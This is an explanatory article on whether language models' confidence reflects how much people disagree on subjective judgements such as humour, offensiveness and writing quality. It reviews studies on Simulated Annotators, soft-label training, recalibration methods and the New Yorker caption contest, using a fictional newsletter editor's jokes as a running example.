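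*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked GPT-4-turbo which of two chatbot answers or summaries people would prefer. It then measured AUROC, which is how often the model's confidence was higher on a random case where it agreed with the human majority than on a random case where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model's stated confidence scored 0.55 on both tasks, so it was almost useless for finding the model's mistakes. Token probabilities did better, scoring 0.64 on chatbot answers and 0.73 on summaries.

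The editor could instead ask the model for the pool distribution: "What percentage of subscribers would find this joke funny?" This also takes one short query, and it makes clear what the model is estimating. But a single answer such as "65%" doesn't show how unsure the model is about that percentage. She could also ask for a range, but then someone has to check whether the ranges are reliable.

### Asking several models

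Differences between models can reveal ignorance, especially if each model estimates the pool distribution. Suppose five models estimate that 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50% of subscribers will find the 60/40 joke funny. Their average is 0.6 and the variance of their estimates is 0.005. If the editor treats the five estimates as equally likely values of the real share, the earlier variance formula gives

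0.24 = 0.235 + 0.005,

so almost all the uncertainty is disagreement among subscribers. For the joke that depends on a football song, the models might say 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%. The average is 0.5, and the formula gives

0.25 = 0.105 + 0.145.

The totals are nearly the same, but more than half of the football joke's uncertainty comes from ignorance. The editor would learn much less from yes-or-no answers, because the models could split three to two in either case.

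This method can fail because models are trained on much of the same text and can share gaps in knowledge. If the football song is missing from the training data of all five models, they might all estimate 50%, and their agreement would make them appear well informed.

Varying the prompt or the model is easier than finding five different models. Wang and colleagues gave each pair of answers to the judge once in each order, because LLM judges tend to favour one position. For a small Llama model on one dataset, picking a winner for each order and then combining the winners gave 57% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gave 73%. When the two orders give different results, the cause is a flaw in the judge, so the difference isn't evidence that people are divided.

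Another option is *Monte Carlo dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network on each run and measures how much the output varies across runs. It requires access to the model's internals and many runs per question; Moore, Watson and colleagues used 30.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that larger panels of models gave better probabilities than panels of only the most accurate ones. Li used between 38 and 174 judges on four benchmarks and calibrated their combined votes on labelled examples. The full panel had a lower log loss than the five most accurate judges on every benchmark, including one where the full panel's loss was 0.006 and the five judges' was 0.013. Weak judges can help because their errors may be predictable. In Li's model, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the calibration reverses its votes.

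These benchmarks have answer keys, though. A log loss of 0.006 means that the panel typically gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. For a random subscriber's reaction to the 60/40 joke, no panel could get an expected log loss below 0.67. Li's result is a good reason to keep weak judges when the aim is to detect errors, but it doesn't show that the judges' disagreements match human readers'.

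### Simulated Annotators

Jung and colleagues proposed a method called *Simulated Annotators*, in which one model imitates several human raters. The editor would start with, say, five subscribers who have each rated five jokes. She puts the first subscriber's five ratings into the prompt, adds the new joke, and looks up the probability of each label. She does the same for the other four and averages the results. The label with the highest average is the answer, and its average is the confidence:

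confidence = max over labels y of (1/N) Σ p(y | joke, examples from rater j),

where N is the number of imitated raters and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose the probabilities of "funny" are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.62, so the answer is "funny" with a confidence of 0.62. This takes five queries per joke, each longer than usual because it includes examples. It also takes 25 human ratings, which the editor can reuse.

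The method is meant to capture disagreement, but the average alone can't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If the model gave all five imitated subscribers a probability of 0.62, the confidence would be the same even though their probabilities didn't differ. The editor would have to look at the five separate values to distinguish the two cases.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on the same two tasks with GPT-4-turbo. They also tried replacing the individual raters' choices in the examples with random labels or the majority's labels. ECE here means voted-label ECE, and lower is better.

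| Source of the confidence | ECE, chatbot answers | AUROC, chatbot answers | ECE, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Examples with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Examples with majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Examples with individual raters' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

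Simulated Annotators did best on both tasks, but imitating people explains only part of its advantage. When the labels in its examples were random, it still achieved about 85% of its improvement in ECE over token probabilities on chatbot answers, and about 75% on summaries. Most of the improvement in calibration must therefore come from something else, such as averaging over several prompts. Real labels mattered more for spotting mistakes on summaries, where random ones barely improved the AUROC. Individual raters' labels worked only slightly better than the majority's, so having just one label per example is not much of a disadvantage.

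A system can have a low voted-label ECE even if its confidence doesn't match the split among people. Jung and colleagues have more direct evidence from a set of chatbot comparisons, each rated by three to five people. On average, 81.5% of raters agreed with the majority where the system's confidence was too low for it to decide, compared with 90.2% where it did decide. So raters disagreed more where the system was less confident, as they should if its confidence tracks human disagreement. The gap is more meaningful than it looks, because small panels exaggerate agreement. Even when people are evenly split on an item, the majority in a panel of three averages 75%.

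Jung and colleagues use the confidence in a deferral system designed to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. Going from one imitated rater to five raised the system's coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cost of the queries.

For the 60/40 joke, the six methods compare as follows.

| Method | Fictional result | Uncertainty it can reflect | Cost per joke |
|---|---|---|---|
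| Token probability | 0.95 | Both, combined | One short query, with access to probabilities |
| Repeated samples | 0.95 | Both, combined | 20 short queries |
| Stated confidence | 0.85 | Ignorance, in principle | One short query |
| Asking for the pool distribution | 0.65 | Disagreement | One short query |
| Several models that estimate the pool distribution | 0.60, with a range of 0.50 to 0.70 | Both, separately | Five short queries |
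| Simulated Annotators | 0.62 | Mainly disagreement, with some ignorance | Five long queries, plus 25 reusable ratings |

### Which estimates track human disagreement?

A useful estimate should show more uncertainty on the items that divide people most. Moore, Watson and colleagues tested this on 38 Pew Research Center opinion questions, each with at least 5,000 human responses. They measured human uncertainty as the entropy of the responses and compared it with eight uncertainty measures from Llama and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters. For most models, human uncertainty had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the answer probabilities, the variation under Monte Carlo dropout, and the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, but not with the models' reports on their own answers.

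With only 38 questions, this is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 15, and the researchers tried many combinations of model and measure. The pattern also changed with model size, as larger models did better on the first two measures and worse on the third.

A follow-up, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), used 2,998 survey questions and ten models. For every model, the entropy over the answer options correlated with human uncertainty at 0.5 or higher. The probability of the most likely token was much less reliable. Some of the correlation may arise because the number of options varied between questions, and more options allow higher entropy in both people and models.

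The same models were bad at predicting what people think. The best one picked the most popular answer 43% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. Ranking the options by model probability gave an order that matched the human ranking about as well as a random order would. The editor might be able to use a model like this to identify a divisive question, but not to find out which side is larger.

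The entropy measures that tracked human disagreement also tended to be higher when the models got factual questions wrong. They are therefore useful as general warnings, but they reflect the models' ignorance as well as human disagreement.

Results were weaker for models trained to classify texts. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) trained three older language models, including BERT, on labels decided by raters' votes for emotion, film reviews and hate speech, and compared the entropy of each model's predictions with the entropy of the votes. The best method was a *deep ensemble*, which averages several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Its correlation with human disagreement was 0.22 for emotion and 0.21 for film reviews, and all the methods did much worse on hate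 speech. Models trained on the raters' vote shares reached between 0.29 and 0.375. These correlations would probably be higher with more raters, since the datasets had only about three to six per text, which gives a rough measure of disagreement.

An ensemble can miss disagreement among raters when its models are trained on majority-vote labels. If 60% of raters find a certain kind of joke funny, the majority label will usually be "funny", and every model in the ensemble will learn to predict that label. More training data will only make the models agree more.

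Alies and colleagues also tried *label smoothing*, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the voted label to the others during training. Its predictions were closer to the raters' shares than the ensemble's were, but its correlation with disagreement was lower. Like temperature scaling, it makes the model less confident about everything without identifying which items are contested. The methods often picked out different items as uncertain. When each method was used to list the 100 film-review sentences BERT was most uncertain about, only 18 sentences appeared on all three lists.

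The broadest comparison is *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026). It tests models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. For each of the five datasets, the researchers used 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority.

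Researchers either asked a model what percentage of raters would choose a label, or asked it ten times which label was most likely and counted the answers. On randomly chosen items, the stated percentage tracked human disagreement better than the counts did in 95% of 120 comparisons, and was closer to the raters' actual split in 92.5%. On contested items, it was closer to the actual split in 98% of comparisons. Counting repeated answers was usually better at predicting the majority label.

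This comparison isn't entirely fair to sampling. A perfect model that is asked for the most likely label of the 60/40 joke should answer "funny" all ten times, so much of the difference may come from the question rather than the method. The editor should still ask the model for the split if she wants to know it.

But the models' percentages were often far off. On the contested items, the average error was between 19 and 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of model and prompt. An AI that always answered 50% would have been at most 17 points off on any of them, because the researchers had selected items that were close to evenly split. On the random items, where a constant answer is useless for finding disagreement, the average correlation between predicted and human variance was 0.36 to 0.42 for hate speech but only 0.10 to 0.18 for chatbot preferences, which are closer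 to a judgement of writing quality.

Adding five examples with their human ratings to the prompt improved results for hate speech but made them worse for chatbot preferences. Larger models were better overall, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than with estimating how raters split on contested items. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human ratings beat the best language models on most of the datasets.

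### Why a consistent model can miss a split

Twenty people differ in age, taste and what they have read, whereas twenty answers sampled from one model all come from the same network. How much those answers vary depends on how developers trained the model and what the prompt asks for. A model can give the same answer every time because it has correctly identified the majority's view, or because it is confidently wrong.

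Written reasoning can make a model look even more certain. Suppose 70% of the arguments a model might write about a joke end in "funny" and 30% in "not funny". Once it has written one, it will give the matching label a probability close to 1. The editor can only see the 70/30 split by sampling many arguments.

Wang and colleagues measured how the spread of AI judges' scores changed when the judges gave a brief explanation before the verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on one dataset with the explanation. When it had to choose between two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002. In 30 of 40 comparisons that used average scores, the judges were more accurate without the explanation. The researchers looked at only one explanation per case, so they couldn't measure how much the verdict varied between explanations.

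By contrast, Ni and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made ordinary chat models' estimates of the split more accurate in about 70% of comparisons. The two results are compatible because the models had different tasks. A model asked for a percentage can use its reasoning to consider how different readers might react, but when a model has to give a verdict, its reasoning tends to become an argument for one side.

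Training is another likely cause of narrow answers. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers score these predictions with log loss. If 60% of comparable texts call a joke funny, the best prediction is 0.6, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Suppose it earns 1 point whenever its answer matches a random rater's. If it says "funny" with probability q, its expected reward is

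0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q = 1. A model that gives both answers in the right proportions earns less than one that always sides with the majority.

Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the standard penalty, the odds that maximise the training objective are the original odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In this example, the original odds are 1.5 and d is 0.2. If β is 0.1, the new odds are about 11, so the probability of "funny" rises from 60% to 92%. How far a real model moves towards these odds depends on the rewards and the data.

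The pressure should be strongest in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a program checks answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Ni and colleagues compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which had this kind of reasoning training, with chat models built on the same base models and trained on human preferences. On contested items, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the split among human labellers in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On random items, the results were mixed. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

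The averages suggest that reasoning itself isn't the problem. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models did worse on contested items in all five datasets than chat models that reasoned step by step. But in four of the five, they did better than chat models that answered immediately.

To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the rating guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3 considered people with different backgrounds. This fits the idea that models trained on problems with one right answer learn to treat other questions as if they had one too. But the sample is small, and the written reasoning may not show what determined the predictions.

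It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. Most of the reasoning models in the comparison were smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs rather than with the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and many newer models combine training on human preferences with training on checkable problems. An editor using a newer model would need to test its estimates against her own subscribers' ratings.

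## Does training on human disagreement give better estimates?

An editor who has collected subscribers' ratings of jokes can train a model to predict either the majority-vote label for each joke or the share of subscribers who gave each rating. Most developers use the majority-vote label.

### The loss for a 60/40 joke

Suppose 60 of 100 subscribers called a joke funny, and a model gives "funny" a probability of q. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually *cross-entropy*, which is the log loss of each label weighted by that label's share in the target. With a soft label, the loss is

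L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

If 60% of labellers choose "funny" and the model gives that label probability q, the cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). Its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is negative below q = 0.6 and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at q = 0.6. With the majority label, the target is 100% "funny" and the loss is −ln q, which falls until q reaches 1.

| Model's probability of "funny" | Loss with soft label | Loss with voted label |
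|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

The editor would get the same result by treating the 100 votes as 100 training examples. Sixty of them have a loss of −ln q and forty have a loss of −ln(1 − q), so their average loss is the formula above. She doesn't need many votes on any one joke, because one random vote on each of many similar jokes also moves the model's estimate towards 0.6, though less steadily.

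Even with the right loss, the model gives good estimates only if it can learn from the text which jokes divide people. Otherwise, it can do no better than predict the average share for every joke.

### Rating scales

Developers lose more information by reducing ratings to a single label when raters use a scale. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives the example of five raters who score an item 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The soft label is 0.2 for a score of 0, 0.6 for 1 and 0.2 for 2. A model trained on the average, which is 1, can't learn that the raters differed. If a developer instead counts any score above 0 as a "yes" and keeps only the majority's answer, the label doesn't show that one rater chose 0.

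*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training on averages or cut-offs of human ratings causes systematic miscalibration on subjective tasks. Earlier explanations mostly focused on the model's design or the way developers optimise it, rather than the training target. On several subjective tasks, models trained on the full distribution of ratings matched the human distributions more closely and were better calibrated than models trained on averages or cut-offs. They also predicted about as well or better and needed much less recalibration.

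Ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the scores. If everyone gives a joke a 4, a model that puts most of its probability on 3 gets the same loss as one that puts it on 0, as long as both give the same probability to 4. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* deals with this by replacing the five-way question with four yes-or-no questions about whether the score is above 0, 1, 2 and 3. The target for each question is the share of raters who scored above that threshold. If 20% of raters give a 0, 60% a 1 and 20% a 2, the targets are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Each question has its own cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when the model's probability of "yes" equals the target.

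Another option is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 0.2 from a score of 1 to a score of 2 adds 0.2 to the distance, and moving it from 1 to 4 adds 0.6. But like distribution distance, it favours overconfident predictions when there are few raters.

### Better labels or softer labels?

Soft labels can improve a model even if the disagreement they record doesn't help, because collecting several ratings per item also corrects wrong labels. A model trained on a single corrected label per item might do just as well.

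In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects using images of digits, some handwritten and some generated by a model to be ambiguous. They recruited 480 people, and about six people labelled each image by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the generated ones.

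The researchers then trained small neural networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The new majority labels and the soft labels favour the same digit, so any difference between their results comes from the weight that soft labels give to other digits. On handwritten images that divided the raters, soft labels that gave "unsure" half the weight of "yes" raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over the new majority labels, depending on the network. The researchers found a larger benefit in calibration on difficult images and in consistency across training runs.

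Handwritten digits aren't subjective, since the writer of a "7" knows what it is, but the comparison matters for subjective tasks too. If the editor replaces one old rating per joke with six new ones, she should train a model on the majority labels from the new ratings before she credits the soft labels with any improvement.

### Moral values

*Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) tested soft labels on the more subjective task of identifying the moral concerns or human values that a text expresses. One person might think a tweet about a politician's lack of compassion is about care, while another thinks it is about fairness. The three datasets cover arguments, Reddit posts and tweets, with three to five raters per item.

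They compared one RoBERTa model trained on the raters' vote shares with the averaged predictions of five copies trained on voted labels. The first comparison below uses distribution distance, where lower is better. The second uses the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the votes. The third uses F1, which measures how well the model finds the voted labels.

| Dataset | Distance, voted → soft | Correlation, voted → soft | F1, voted → soft |
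|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.134 → 0.122 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.639 → 0.634 |
| Reddit posts | 0.113 → 0.103 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.730 → 0.712 |
| Tweets | 0.119 → 0.117 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.828 → 0.821 |

Soft labels helped on all three datasets but made predictions of the majority slightly worse. Distance improved only modestly, and hardly at all on tweets. The comparison is demanding, though, because averaging five models usually improves calibration by itself. Noise from such small panels also increases both models' distances and hides some of the difference between them.

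The estimates improved mainly on contested items. On Reddit posts that raters agreed about, the soft-label models stayed too uncertain, so the training had partly replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. The researchers suggest stopping training earlier or using a loss that treats contested and uncontested items differently.

They also trained Flan-T5, a language model, on each rater's label as a separate example. In theory, the best predictions are the same as with soft labels, but training can fail to reach them. Flan-T5 learned the task badly on two of the three datasets. Its F1 was 0.50 on Reddit posts and 0.46 on tweets, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 when it was trained on voted labels. The entropy of its predictions was also almost uncorrelated with the entropy of the raters' labels.

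### Training a language model to state the split

Lu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1, to give a label, an explanation and a stated confidence that matches the raters' agreement. In the first of two training phases, the models imitate reference answers whose explanations GPT-4o wrote after seeing how the raters split. This phase gives labels more weight when raters agree and explanations more weight when they disagree. A unanimous item's label has three times the weight of a 60/40 item's label.

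The second phase is reinforcement learning. The model's reward is 1 minus the distribution distance between its stated confidence and the raters' votes, plus a reward for an explanation that resembles the reference. Unlike a reward for matching one random rater, the first term encourages the model to report disagreement among raters.

The offensiveness dataset has 9,649 posts with five raters each. The correlations here are between the predicted and actual shares for each label, so they aren't comparable with Falk and Lapesa's.

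| Training | Qwen-3: distance | Qwen-3: correlation | Llama 3.1: distance | Llama 3.1: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.269 | 0.58 | 0.316 | 0.50 |
| Voted labels | 0.196 | 0.63 | 0.240 | 0.62 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 0.173 | 0.67 | 0.193 | 0.66 |
| Full method | 0.160 | 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.72 |

The full method also predicted the voted label slightly better than training on voted labels alone, with about 83% accuracy compared with 82%. Part of the remaining distance between its estimates and the raters' labels is noise, because each post had only five raters.

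Some of the advantage over voted labels comes from the set-up, because the models trained only on voted labels had no practice at stating a confidence before the researchers tested them on it. The reward also uses distribution distance, which can favour overconfidence when there are so few raters.

Training on one task also transferred poorly to another. After training on sarcasm, Qwen-3's average distance on offensive posts fell from 0.269 to 0.228, but its correlation with the raters' shares dropped from 0.58 to 0.53. An editor who wants to know how jokes divide her subscribers will probably need ratings of jokes.

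*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same approach to LLM judges that compare two outputs. It offers one training method for items with detailed preference shares and another for items with only a few yes-or-no labels. It also shows that when some items divide people, a judge who can only answer yes or no scores worse under a strictly proper scoring rule than one who reports the true share. This applies to humans too. If the editor uses one random subscriber's yes or no to predict another's reaction to the 60/40 joke, the expected Brier score is 0.48, but predicting 0.6 lowers it to 0.24.

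### A shared test

These methods are hard to compare because each team uses its own data and measures. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that gave teams the same four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and sentence inference. Teams predicted the split of ratings on each item in one task and each rater's choice in the other. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

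Two approaches to predicting the split did well enough that neither can be ruled out. PromotionGo, the team that came first at predicting splits on irony, trained a multilingual model related to RoBERTa and added altered copies of the training texts. Other teams predicted individual raters' answers first. Opt-ICL, for instance, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, then gave it as many of one rater's past answers as would fit in the prompt. It added up the predicted answers for all the raters to get the split.

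*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tried two approaches on sarcasm, which raters scored from 1 to 6. One was to fine-tune a model on the distribution of ratings, with a loss that accounts for their order. The other was to show a language model examples of each rater's answers. Fine-tuning gave results competitive with the second approach.

A third team compared ways of combining or choosing among several answers from the same language model. Averaging the answers or taking a majority vote reliably helped, but picking the best one, which works in mathematics, did not. This makes sense when the goal is to estimate how human judgements are split, since no single answer needs to be better than the others.

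Earlier editions of the competition scored predicted splits with cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because it behaved counterintuitively. They now use sums of absolute differences for the irony and inference tasks, and Wasserstein distance for the two rating-scale tasks. These measures can also favour overconfident predictions, because most items have only about four to six raters.

### Comparing a classifier with a predicted crowd

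Soft labels don't always lower a classifier's confidence enough to be useful. In hate speech experiments published in 2024, soft labels from three to five raters barely lowered the model's confidence on contested posts, so the researchers instead used the ratings to train a separate model to predict how raters would split. They let the classifier abstain when its own probabilities differed too much from that prediction.

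Suppose the crowd model predicts that 60% of subscribers will find a joke funny. If the classifier gives "funny" a probability of 0.95, the distribution distance is 0.35 and the classifier might abstain. If it gives 0.65, the distance is 0.05 and it answers "funny". The editor sets the largest distance she will accept, and the classifier abstains more often when she lowers that limit.

On hate speech and sentence inference, this rule matched or beat existing ways of deciding when a model should abstain. It lets a classifier answer on a divisive item if the classifier correctly predicts the split, such as 60/40. Whether that is desirable depends on what the editor wants to know. A classifier that correctly gives a 99% chance that most subscribers like the joke would have to abstain, because the crowd model gives the chance that an individual subscriber likes it. The rule also depends on the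 crowd model. If both models learned from the same few ratings, they can agree because they make the same mistake.

### Recalibration without retraining

Retraining isn't always possible, and it may not be necessary if the model's scores already contain useful information. Tao and colleagues adjust only the model's outputs. Four of their methods differ mainly in the human labels they need.

*Soft-label temperature scaling* fits a single temperature, as usual, but minimises cross-entropy against the share of raters who chose each label instead of against the voted label. *Dirichlet-Soft* is more flexible. It computes each label's new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant, so it can correct a model that tends to underestimate a particular label. With three labels, it fits 12 numbers instead of one.

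*Monte Carlo temperature scaling* fits the temperature to individual votes drawn from each item's raters, using as few as one vote per item. *Label-smooth temperature scaling* needs only voted labels. It calculates how far the model's probability for the voted label falls short of 1 on average, then takes that amount from the voted label in every target and spreads it evenly over all the labels. If the average probability is 0.8 and there are two labels, the target becomes 0.9 for the voted label and 0.1 for the other.

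The table shows true-label ECE, in percent, for an image classifier and two sentence-inference models.

| Method | Human labels per item | Images, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature scaling | Voted label | 4.29 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Soft-label temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Monte Carlo temperature scaling | One random vote | 1.45 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
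| Dirichlet-Soft | All votes | 1.25 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Label-smooth temperature scaling | Voted label | 1.57 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

Across eight pairings of model and dataset, Dirichlet-Soft reduced true-label ECE by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, and the label-smooth method reduced it by 9–77%. Half of the pairings used datasets labelled by real people, ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 51 people for each small photograph. On these, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 71–84% and the label-smooth method by 47–77%. The other half used two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, with simulated dermatologists. The simulated disagreement depends only on the diagnosis, so all melanoma images are equally contested, and the simulation can't show how well a method handles an individual image that is unusually difficult.

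The choice of labels to fit to mattered more than the flexibility of the method. When the researchers fitted the same 12 numbers to voted labels on ChaosNLI, RoBERTa's true-label ECE was 11.55%, worse than with ordinary temperature scaling. A method that chose a different temperature for each item, also fitted to voted labels, did no better than a single temperature in any of the eight pairings.

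A lower ECE doesn't always mean better predictions, as we saw with the AI that gave every joke a 70% chance. One of Tao and colleagues' other methods, which adjusts only the confidence in the top answer, cut RoBERTa's true-label ECE on ChaosNLI to 2.65%, but its log loss was 0.934, worse than the 0.886 for ordinary temperature scaling. Dirichlet-Soft improved both, with a log loss of 0.839. If the editor cares about the whole split, she should choose a method by log loss or Brier score.

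The label-smooth method needs no new ratings, but it could fail badly on matters of taste because it estimates human disagreement from the model's own errors and doubts. Suppose an AI correctly identifies the majority's view of every joke with 99% confidence, while subscribers split 60/40 on all of them. The AI's confidence is only 0.01 short of certainty, so the method sets the target for the majority's view at 0.995, and the AI remains far too confident about what each subscriber thinks. On one of the skin datasets, the method had the opposite problem and made a model less confident than the simulated raters' votes justified.

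### How many raters per item?

For recalibration, one randomly chosen rater per item is enough. In all eight pairings, Monte Carlo temperature scaling with one vote per item came within 0.6 percentage points of the version with all the votes. On the photographs, going from 2 to 51 raters lowered true-label ECE by less than 0.3 points, and about 250 images were enough for good results. The method can work with so little information about each image because it estimates only a single temperature, using the votes on all the images.

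If new items are easy to find, spreading a fixed number of ratings over more items also gives a more precise estimate. Suppose the editor can collect 1,000 ratings and wants to check whether the AI's average confidence is right. On average, 60% of subscribers find a joke funny, and this share varies between jokes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One rating on each of 1,000 jokes estimates the average share with a standard error of 1.5 points. With five ratings on each of 200 jokes, the standard error is 2 points, because a smaller sample of jokes tends to be less representative.

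Training a model to recognise contested items is harder, and the results so far don't establish a minimum number of raters. Six raters per image were enough for soft labels to help with digits. Three to five gave modest gains on moral values but barely lowered confidence on contested hate speech. Small panels often miss a split. If people divide 60/40 on a joke, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and five raters 9% of the time. A model can average out this noise if it is trained on many similar jokes, but not if the reasons people disagree differ from joke to joke.

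Checking the predictions for individual jokes still takes dozens of raters per joke. However many raters the editor uses per joke, they have to be a random sample of the pool. If Maria gives the only rating for all 1,000 jokes, the editor calibrates the AI to Maria's ratings instead of the pool's.

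## How well do models predict what people find funny or well written, and which people?

A model trained on readers' votes can predict which of two cartoon captions a crowd will prefer about as well as professional humorists. Predicting what one person will find funny is much harder, and few researchers have checked whether models are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong.

### The New Yorker caption contest

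Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Other readers rate these online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of these ratings, more than 250 million for 2.2 million captions.

The contest uses a *multi-armed bandit* algorithm, which shows promising captions to more voters as the ratings come in. Serious contenders get 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, while captions with little chance of winning get fewer than 100. For a caption that 60% of voters find funny, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 2,500 ratings and 7 points with 50. The ratings can also understate how funny a weak caption is, because one that gets low early ratings by chance is shown to few further voters who could correct its score.

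Researchers have mostly used the ratings to rank captions. In the standard test, a model reads a description of the cartoon and two captions, one from the top ten and one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009, and picks the funnier caption. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, found that the models of the time were worse than people at ranking captions, matching them to cartoons and explaining the jokes. Versions of GPT-4 later reached about 67% on the ranking test, where random guessing would score 50%.

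Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, raised this to 82.4%. They used 379 contests, 279 for training and 100 for testing, and addressed three possible causes of failure. One was that 23.5% of the cartoon descriptions written by GPT-4o contained errors. For example, it described a cartoon of a clerk selling a woman hot dogs as two tourists studying a map at the foot of a pyramid. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Another was poor understanding of the jokes. Adding explanations by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised accuracy to 76%, while GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%.

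The third possible cause was that GPT-4o didn't share the voters' taste. The researchers first tried nine personas, such as a lawyer who grew up with the magazine. The best one raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Telling the model to imagine it was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, made no difference.

Training on the crowd's preferences worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, half from the ranks used in the standard test and half from a harder version with captions ranked 30–39 and 300–309. They also asked five experts, including Mankoff, to pick the funnier caption in similar pairs.

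| | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority of the five experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The comparison with experts is rough. They judged only 50 pairs for each test, so the majority's 84% has a standard error of about 5 points. They also saw the cartoons themselves, and their pairs came from slightly different ranks. According to a caption in the paper, the model outperformed the best expert, but in the figures and main text Mankoff is slightly ahead. There are too few pairs to tell whether the model or Mankoff is better.

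Zhou and colleagues scored both the model and the experts on how often they agreed with the voters, so "expert-level" refers only to that agreement. Mankoff agreed with the voters on 85% of pairs, and the other 15% may reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes. The experts also disagreed with one another. Two of them picked the same caption 77% of the time on the standard test and 68% on the harder one. The researchers didn't measure how well the model predicted the experts' choices.

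The training set was small, but each top caption's rank is based on a large number of human ratings. An editor who built 5,580 pairs from five ratings per joke would have much noisier training data.

### What the caption studies leave out

Zhou and colleagues report the model's accuracy but not its confidence, so we can't tell from their results whether it is calibrated. It would be useful to check calibration on each test separately, because opposite errors can cancel out, as they did for the AI that gave every joke a 70% chance. A model that was 73% confident about every pair would look calibrated on an equal mix of the two tests, but it would be about 10 percentage points underconfident on the standard test and about 10 points overconfident on the harder one.

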